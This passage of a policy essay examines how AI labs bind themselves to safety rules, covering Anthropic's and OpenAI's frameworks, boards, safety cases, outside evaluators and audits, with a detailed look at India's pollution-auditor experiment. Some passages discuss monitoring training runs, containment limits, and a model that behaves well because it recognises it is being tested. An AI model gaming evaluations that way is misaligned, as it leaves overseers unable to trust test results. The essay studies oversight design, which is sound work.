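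| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A close rival has weak or unknown safeguards | Nothing definite, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The new policy therefore restrains an impatient manager at a lab with a clear lead, but it lets a lab hurry when it is in a close race with a careless rival. Gan calculates that most of the pressure to rush comes from such races.

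Anthropic explains this gap by arguing that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid, and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make.

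Critics see the change as a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that some outsiders now give no weight to any lab's safety commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a defender of the change accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment. A critic replies that employees had told him more than a dozen times that it had.

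The critics have the stronger argument about trust. Anthropic already had strong rivals in 2023, so it could have foreseen competitive pressure and should have allowed for it in the pledge. But Anthropic may be right that a pause by one lab would achieve little, as Gan's model also implies.

A weakness of the policy is that Anthropic can change it itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them. Anthropic revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including five times in 2026. On 14 May 2025, it stopped requiring its next level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying that level to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that such insiders made little difference to the risks in question. That may be correct, but outsiders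 can't tell whether the launch date influenced the decision.

If Anthropic breaks its own rules, the breach is easier to see than at many companies. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to show the full version to at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. However, until July 2026 it had promised the full version to all staff with regular clearance. It also commissions an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures.

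### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also ties development to risk levels. The first version, from December 2023, allowed OpenAI to continue developing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was below "critical".

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements for a type of risk if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase it. It must also announce that it is lowering them and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition prevents two labs with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, but the least careful developer's safeguards still determine how low the others can go.

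OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, so the clause was probably still in force then. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting the framework in August. It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep the clause.

Because OpenAI must announce any adjustment, this clause is easier to check than one that allowed silent exceptions. OpenAI would still decide for itself whether the conditions applied, and it would have to judge a rival's safeguards without seeing much of them. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI complained in late November that it has to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards.

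The main rule in the framework's 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a model with critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. The company measured the danger, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient, then released the model that month.

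The rule had practical effects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter standards for research had caused significant costs and delays, and that many Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August. But OpenAI might have imposed those standards after the Hugging Face break-in even if it had no framework.

### A reserved share of computing power

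A developer can also promise resources. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would give its superalignment team, which Jan Leike co-led, 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured.

Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, says the allocation "never fully materialized". Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after making the promise.

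The wording made OpenAI's pledge hard to enforce. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, then used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use each year, for a total of 1,500 over four years. Twenty per cent of what it had secured would be 20 units, or 1.3 per cent of the total, while 20 per cent of everything it used would be 300 units. A reader could easily assume the pledge meant the larger figure, and without published accounts nobody outside the company could check whether it had provided even the smaller one.

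The 2024 proposal to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use would avoid this ambiguity, because the amount would grow with the budget. By the earlier estimate, a third of Anthropic's computing costs for the first half of 2026 would be about $2bn, compared with very roughly $350m for safety work.

But a lab that commits a fixed share of its budget to safety has an incentive to relabel other spending as safety. If it spends 10 per cent on safety and 25 per cent on making its products more reliable, it could call both "safety" and report 35 per cent without running any extra tests. An outside accountant with a fixed definition of safety spending could prevent some of this, but the lab could still meet its target by funding research papers while neglecting routine checks.

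Tying the spending to the activity that creates the danger may work better. For models above a certain capability, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools. Help Net Security reports that this adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work being monitored. As long as the rule stands, managers can't postpone that spending while the training continues. OpenAI could still drop the rule or use cheaper monitors that miss more.

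Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. This is a substantial investment, but the company can move these employees back as easily as it reassigned them.

### Trusts and board committees

A rule is harder to change if someone with no stake in the next launch has to agree. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust for this purpose. The trustees own no company shares, and the company designed the Trust to choose a growing number of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority.

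Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and since April 2026 Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends largely on the risks that rivals already create, both the board and the Trust must approve the report, so the trustees have a veto when competitive pressure is greatest.

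But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy, so it could remove this veto without the trustees' consent. The trustees could respond by choosing different directors, but the launch they wanted to stop might happen first. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' agreement. The Trust's best-known decisions are appointments, such as adding Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to the board in 2025, and there is no public record of it stopping a model.

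At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release. OpenAI accepted these arrangements in 2025 in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to challenge its conversion into a more conventional company. Because of those agreements, OpenAI can't abandon the arrangements as easily as it can revise a policy. Of the designs considered here, they most limit a developer's ability to change its own rules.

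The committee's independence is less certain. When the agreements took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that its safety decisions "may be" reviewed by an internal advisory group and overseen by the committee, which allows for decisions that neither examines. A committee also depends on staff for its evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

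The most dramatic recorded case of a safety-minded board using its power was the brief removal of Sam Altman in 2023. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence about the committee, because managers had their own stated reasons not to release the model. The committee would face a harder test if it opposed releasing a model that managers wanted to release.

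### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use or training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A developer may carry on after an ordinary test if evaluators find no problems, but a safety case requires positive reasons to continue, so a shortage of evidence counts against the developer.

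On 28 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because it does not yet know how to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

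1. The training team explains how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically. The company must also have a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new flaw undermines the safety case.

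The dissent report is meant to catch safety cases written by people who already assume the system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that its safety case had been a paperwork exercise, carried out by people who assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Someone whose job is to argue against the safety case is more likely to challenge such an assumption, provided that their promotion doesn't depend on the team they criticise.

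Three vetoes may protect less than they seem to, because the reviewers may not judge independently. If they did, and each had a 50 per cent chance of rejecting a bad case, at least one would reject it 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5³). But all three work for OpenAI. If they rely on the same evidence and feel the same pressure to release, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance that at least one rejects the case could be close to 50 per cent. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and ordinary technical staff, to avoid concentrating them at one level of management.

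OpenAI also wants to hold the senior leader of a training run directly accountable for the safety case and the response to incidents, and to include this in performance reviews. This is one of the few published attempts by a lab to change the personal rewards that discourage staff from doing checks. It could also give leaders a reason to play down incidents, as Chinese officials did with accidents. The guidelines would make incidents harder to play down by requiring tamper-proof records of what AI agents do and giving auditors enough access to verify the safety case.

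The automatic pause comes closest to binding a developer in advance, because nobody has to find the courage to stop a run. Under a similar rule that OpenAI already had in August, staff were expected to pause the affected activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Somebody could still weaken the rule by raising the threshold for an alert, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

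*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. In November OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It has also promised to publish its findings after serious incidents, which would reveal some bad safety cases, but only after they had failed.

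### What it costs to retreat

If a developer can rewrite its rules whenever it likes, they may be only forecasts of what it will want to do. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its pledge to pause when it began to expect that keeping it would be expensive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi sees a similar retreat at OpenAI, where Altman promised outside evaluators the same access as employees and the company later offered them less.

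Publishing a rule makes it more expensive for a developer to abandon. Suppose the gain from escaping a rule is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $200m, and nobody can break the rule secretly. If abandoning it openly costs $60m, the rule will hold 30 per cent of the time, and if that cost rises to $120m, it will hold 60 per cent of the time. A public rule can therefore restrain a manager who wants to save a week before a launch, even if it would fail when being first was worth billions, so self-imposed rules are a better remedy for short-term thinking than for a race between developers.

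It is harder to say how much a developer loses in practice when it drops a pledge. Anthropic held a record share sale nine months after it dropped its own, so investors don't seem to have punished it much. Losing recruits may matter more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined Anthropic because of particular responsible practices, and that rivals became more interested in those practices when candidates mentioned them. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but a company that competes for a few thousand skilled people has reason to care what they think of its promises.

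California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so breaking one can also have legal consequences. Developers can still change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons. The law therefore does more to discourage them from quietly breaking a framework than from openly weakening it. Both companies have also written separate documents to meet legal requirements, and OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. A company might be able to abandon such practices without breaking the law.

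Making every rule permanent would be a mistake. An early version of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment at least every three months, and the company found that this led its teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. OpenAI considers its original framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A developer could leave room to correct such mistakes by making rules easy to strengthen but slow to weaken. For example, it could give 90 days' notice before relaxing a rule and keep applying the old version to any model already in training, so that most launch pressure would pass before the change took effect.

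A developer may also hold back when no rule requires it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. This fits Stein's model, in which a delay should hurt the share price less if investors know the reason for it. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as there were rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

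In the same announcement, Amodei proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. It may be starting with a small trial, but we would expect the same gap from a company that is willing to wait much longer if its rivals have to wait too.

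## Outside evaluators and auditors

An outside evaluator gets no launch bonus or other benefit when a model ships on time. Its reputation depends partly on finding faults the developer missed, so it has a reason to keep looking for them when the developer's own staff would like to stop.

The developer usually decides whether outsiders see a model before release, how long they have with it and what they may do to it. It often also chooses and pays the evaluator. An evaluator who hopes to test the next model therefore has a reason not to embarrass the developer over this one.

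### Staying on the developer's good side

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that developers give outsiders access to their private models voluntarily and that, "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." He attributed both short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. If he is right, persuading a developer to allow more time for one model would not solve the problem, because the developer could allow less for the next.

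Dependence can also affect how evaluators design a test. Chris Canal of EquiStamp explained to one frontier developer that a responsible cybersecurity test would require him to buy unpublished software flaws. The developer dismissed the concern, saying its model could just look for new flaws on the open internet. A small evaluation company cannot easily refuse a client who prefers the cheaper and riskier method.

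Refusing fees only partly frees an evaluator from dependence on developers. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs their models and a lot of computing. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for running AI models. METR used an OpenAI model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack, so it relied on the company it was investigating for both the credits and the model. This does not show that METR softened its findings, but if OpenAI had stopped at $100,000, METR could have done only about a quarter of the work.

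A developer can benefit from choosing its evaluator even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is borderline, and each of five evaluators independently has a 50 per cent chance of judging it unsafe. An evaluator picked at random would give a favourable report half the time. A developer that could find out all five opinions in advance and hire the most favourable evaluator would get a favourable report 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵).

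Government evaluators may need permission from a developer, and sometimes from another government, to test a model, even though they don't need the developer's money. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It reversed that decision in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

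### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to make auditors more independent comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

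The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors could not have taken all the readings they reported.

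Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for an audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose about half at random for the new system, which ran for two years, 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
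2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which left the average fee unchanged.

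Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, which let them compare what auditors reported with what was in the air and water.

The old system was thoroughly corrupt. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of readings exceeded the legal limit, while the repeated measurements found that 59 per cent did. Most of the auditors' readings (73 per cent) fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19 per cent of the repeated readings. The auditors aimed for a number that would satisfy the authorities, as did the Chinese provinces that finished just under their death ceilings.

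To measure the effect of the reform across all pollutants, Duflo and colleagues used a model that in simplified form is

C = β₁(A × T) + β₂A + β₃T + region effect + error

C is 1 if a reading is within the legal limit and 0 if it is not. A is 1 for an auditor's reading and 0 for a repeated one, and T is 1 for plants under the new system. The estimate of β₂ was 0.288, so under the old system auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than they should have. The estimate of β₁ was −0.234, so the new system reduced this excess to about 5 points, a fall of 81 per cent.

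Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Since the same firms did both kinds of audit, the reports were more honest because of the different terms rather than better auditors.

Some false reporting continued under the new system. For particles, 39 per cent of auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of repeat readings.

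### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that took part in the study, puts the fall at 28 per cent. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations and accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The fall in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant.

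A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to think the high readings were real, because those plants had a history of violations.

Surprisingly, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest, and many still exceeded the limit afterwards.

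The board's penalties explain this pattern. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10 per cent of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when the reading was above ten times the limit. Honest audits changed the behaviour of plants that risked these penalties.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, but two results offer clues. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. Auditors whose readings engineers had recently repeated also became more accurate at plants under the old system, apparently because they expected checks there too.

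The economists argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could collect a higher fee without doing more work. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeated readings. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. 3ie, which funded the evaluation, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the board approved the changes in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the court's permission. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But by 2019 nobody was repeating readings at the plants. Officials gave no reason, and 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked staff or money, or existing auditors may have used their influence.

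The experiment therefore doesn't show how well Gujarat's present system works. The repeated readings were also the best way to find out, because they showed whether auditors reported truthfully. Two other Indian states studied the reform but changed nothing, and their plants kept certifying their own compliance.

### What carries over to AI

Evaluators of AI models face the same temptation as the auditors in Gujarat, so random assignment and central payment are worth copying. A public body could pick an evaluator at random from a list of qualified organisations and pay it from a fund that all large developers contribute to. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient evaluator or drop one that had given them a bad report.

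The market for AI evaluators is much smaller, though. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms for several hundred plants, while only a few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly, and each may specialise in one kind of danger. A random draw would have to be limited to evaluators with the right skills and no ties to the developer, which might sometimes leave only one candidate. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's affairs. That would suit AI, but it would also give the evaluator and the developer more time to become friends.

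Repeating a measurement is harder in AI testing than at a chimney, where an engineer can return with the same instrument ten days later. Evaluators can repeat part of an AI test if the developer keeps an exact copy of the model. Suppose one team reports that a model broke into a practice network in 12 of 40 attempts, and a second team, using the same method, counts 14. Chance could easily produce that difference. If the second team counted 30, someone should examine how the first team ran its test.

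But neither count shows whether the model is safe to release. That depends on how closely the practice network resembles a real one, how much the model would help a criminal who already has other tools, and how well the safeguards will hold. Two honest evaluators with identical counts could still disagree about the danger. They also have no legal limit, like the one for smoke, to compare their answer with.

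The two teams can also agree and both be wrong. If a model behaves well because it can tell it is being tested, both teams will get the same misleading result. Plants in Gujarat could mislead auditors in a similar way, since they knew the dates of the visits and could run their filters on those days. The engineers who repeated the readings came unannounced. An evaluator could likewise test the released version of a model through an ordinary customer account, without telling the developer. This would expose a developer that had submitted a safer version for testing, but not a model that recognises tests by itself.

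Paying evaluators for accuracy would be the riskiest part to copy. When the right answer isn't known, a fund could reward evaluators only for agreeing with a second team, so they would do best by predicting what that team will say. It would be better to base bonuses on planted faults, as suggested earlier for Chinese cities, because the organisers know how many they planted.

Unannounced repeats of the factual parts of evaluations are still worth having. If a second team repeated one evaluation in five at random, an evaluator that carried out four a year would have a 59 per cent chance of having at least one repeated that year (1 − 0.8⁴). The second team could also check facts such as whether the evaluator read the transcripts it claimed to have read.

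### Who controls the present schemes

Since 2025, developers and governments have set up or promised several kinds of outside checks. Nearly all of these checks let the developer choose the evaluator.

| Scheme | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | How long the evaluator has | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Left to the parties | At least 20 working days suggested for most risks | The developer must weigh it when deciding whether to go ahead |
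| American pre-release review | The government does the review | Taxpayers | Up to 30 days | Nothing automatic |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Depends on the agreement | Continuing access | The developer decides |
| White House Accord | The developer | Not specified | Not specified | A board committee must see that the company fixes the problem |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | One audit a year from 2028 | Publication, and possible fines for breaking the law |
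| California SB 813 | The developer, from organisations the state approves | Left to the parties | Left to the parties | Nothing automatic |

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it give independent evaluators enough information, access and time. If a dangerous fault takes 20 working days to find on average, as assumed earlier, an evaluator with 20 working days would have a 63 per cent chance of finding it.

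The Code lets a developer go without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it might also excuse a developer that found nobody because it offered unattractive terms.

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with continuing access, so it would not have to fit all its work into the weeks before a launch. Anthropic promised to host such evaluators in September 2026. OpenAI made a matching promise, though thezvi thinks it later retreated from it. Of the schemes in the table, embedding best solves the short testing window problem but does the least to reduce the evaluator's dependence on the developer, which can narrow or end the evaluator's access.

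### From 90 days to 30

A May 2026 draft of the executive order on the American review would have given the government 90 days with the most advanced models. Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, according to PPC Land (2026). The order he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days.

Under the same assumption about faults, the chance of finding one would be about 65 per cent in 30 days and about 96 per cent in 90 days, or some 64 working days. Thirty days is the maximum, and a developer could offer the government three days and still comply with the order, because the order describes the arrangement as a "voluntary framework" (R&D World, 2026).

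The industry's objection to 90 days had some merit. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A 90-day review could have ended after the lab's next model was ready. But by this reasoning, the release schedule determines how long a safety check may take, and even 30 days will come to seem unreasonable as developers release models faster.

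The timing favours the evaluators, because the 30 days come before a developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. A problem found then is cheaper to fix than one found in the week of a launch. But the review covers only models with strong cybersecurity skills, which the government measures with a classified test, so it could exclude a model that is dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology.

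Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the executive order. Their support is weak evidence of the order's quality, because it came after the removal of the provision that would have burdened them most. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the order as a continuation of the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023.

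### Promises made at the White House

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 covers more than cybersecurity. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to control and monitor their models during training and in use, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also check this, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports.

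The directors' committee is useful because it lets evaluators report to independent directors as well as to the managers of a launch, who may have no time to read the report. Earlier experience at OpenAI suggests, however, that directors don't always prevail.

According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor judges whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". A company that set low goals for its controls could therefore still receive an excellent report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies one method of testing, so outsiders may have trouble comparing companies' reports.

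Common standards could fill that gap. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. If the three agreed that every evaluator should have at least 20 working days and its own point of access, evaluators could ask for these things without the risk of seeming difficult. But the companies would be writing the rules for their own inspectors, and would be tempted to choose tests they already pass.

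### Audits that the law requires

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, while California and New York don't require one at all. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

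According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, which can't depend on the result. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that auditors must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. They will assess whether the developer has obeyed the law and whether its internal controls are adequate for complying with it.

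These rules exclude the most blatant conflicts of interest, but they don't stop a developer from switching auditors the next year. Gujarat's old system also had rules on auditors' qualifications and conduct, yet auditors still falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. An auditor in Illinois has more to lose from a false report, because the law requires publication and a large professional firm has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in a market with few auditors, but add that it didn't stop the few large credit rating agencies in the United States from giving unreliable ratings before the financial crisis.

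A developer that fails an audit may face action by the state's attorney general, who alone can enforce the law. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalty at $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. Customers and investors may care more about a published failure than about fines of that size.

California Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside AI evaluators and auditors in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to approve "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary, so developers don't have to use these organizations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

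A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 distinguishes two kinds of audit. One checks whether a system complies with state law, and the other compares it with an "advanced safety standard". The second could reveal dangers that no law addresses, but it is voluntary, so the most careful developers are the most likely to request it.

The two states' laws would work better if combined. Illinois requires an audit but lets the developer choose the auditor, while California will have a list of approved organisations but won't require anyone to use it. A state that required the audit and drew the auditor at random from such a list would come close to the first part of the Gujarat reform. It would still need to set the auditor's fee and repeat some of the audit work.

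### Do audits become box-ticking?

An auditor who asks only whether a company followed its procedures can miss an obvious danger. This is a risk in Illinois because developers write the safety frameworks that the auditor will compare with their conduct. But according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a framework must cover how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, its cybersecurity, its use of outside evaluators and the dangers of models it uses internally. Checking whether a company did what its framework promised is worthwhile even if the auditor never examines a model, since the developer may have skipped a test in a hurry.

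Gujarat's factory owners also called their audits useless because the pollution board had never done anything with the reports, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016). In 2010 the High Court refused to abolish the audits and instead ordered the board to act on them, so that the data would not "collect dust in the archives". Unread reports do waste money, but the remedy is to give somebody the duty and the staff to read them, rather than to abolish the audits.

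The Gujarat results suggest a second remedy, which is to publish a list of each fault, its seriousness and the date of its repair. Auditors in Gujarat who had to answer a yes-or-no question reported figures just below the limit. Auditors in Illinois will give a similar verdict on whether a developer has "substantially complied", according to Latham & Watkins. Readers would learn more from the list than from that verdict, and a developer would gain less from a small concession by the auditor.

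### Who can afford an audit

Required audits may also protect the largest companies from competition, because smaller rivals have to spread the same cost over fewer sales. Suppose a thorough audit costs $5m. That would be 1 per cent of revenue for a developer with annual sales of $500m, but about 0.015 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI's support for the state laws adds to this suspicion. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company has endorsed the shared framework of California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard. OpenAI may want to burden smaller rivals, but it also sells in every state, which gives it an equally good reason to prefer one set of rules to 50.

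Illinois requires audits only from large frontier developers, so a start-up with a small model pays nothing for them. Paying auditors from a common fund, with contributions in proportion to revenue, would further reduce the burden on smaller developers. The shortage of good evaluators is harder to solve. If the largest labs hire most of them on long contracts, a smaller developer may be unable to find one at any price, so its models may get less scrutiny.

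### Checks that come too late

A model can also do harm before any outsider tests it, so Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wants outside testing to start during training. Annual audits look especially slow, since a lab that released a model every 49 days would release about seven between audits.

An annual audit can still improve what happens during training if it examines the rules for training. An auditor who finds that a lab ignored its own alarms can't undo the harm, but managers who expect to be asked about alarms at the next audit have a reason to respond to them. This helps with recurring faults but not with a single catastrophe, because the report would come months afterward.

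The best argument for embedded evaluators is that checks during training need someone who is already at the lab. Chan agrees that earlier testing, tighter isolation and closer monitoring would all help, but he doubts that anyone can build a secure container for a system much more intelligent than its makers. An evaluator inside the lab might notice a warning sign sooner than one who arrives a month before release, but could not guarantee that the system will stay contained.

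Working inside a lab creates its own conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client's interests. The Gujarat results are mildly reassuring, since the same audit firms became more honest when the terms of their work changed. An embedded evaluator could be paid by an outside fund, serve a fixed term and have some of its work repeated by a team that has never met the lab's staff. The agreement should also cover what happens when the developer wants the evaluator to leave. If the developer had to publish its reasons each time it ended or narrowed an evaluator's access, outsiders could at least see when it might be punishing an unwelcome report.

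## Common rules, liability and insurance

Common rules, legal liability and insurance change what every developer gains or loses by hurrying. An outside evaluator may find a dangerous fault, but the lab still gains just as much by getting to market first, and most of the harm from an accident still falls on other people.

### One lab's restraint and a rule for all

Gan's model of three racing labs can be used to compare a pledge by one lab with a rule that binds all three. At the start, each lab puts 50 per cent of its computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. One lab then commits to a lower share, and the other two choose their best response.

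| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe if one lab holds back | Probability if a rule binds all three | Part of the rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, one lab almost stops its capability research, but the probability of catastrophe falls by only 18 percentage points, compared with 69 if all three labs do the same. The lab removes most of the danger from its own work, but its two rivals keep competing with each other for the prize. A small cut by one lab would hardly affect its rivals. If the prize were worth less than three times one lab's business, they would respond to a small cut by speeding up.

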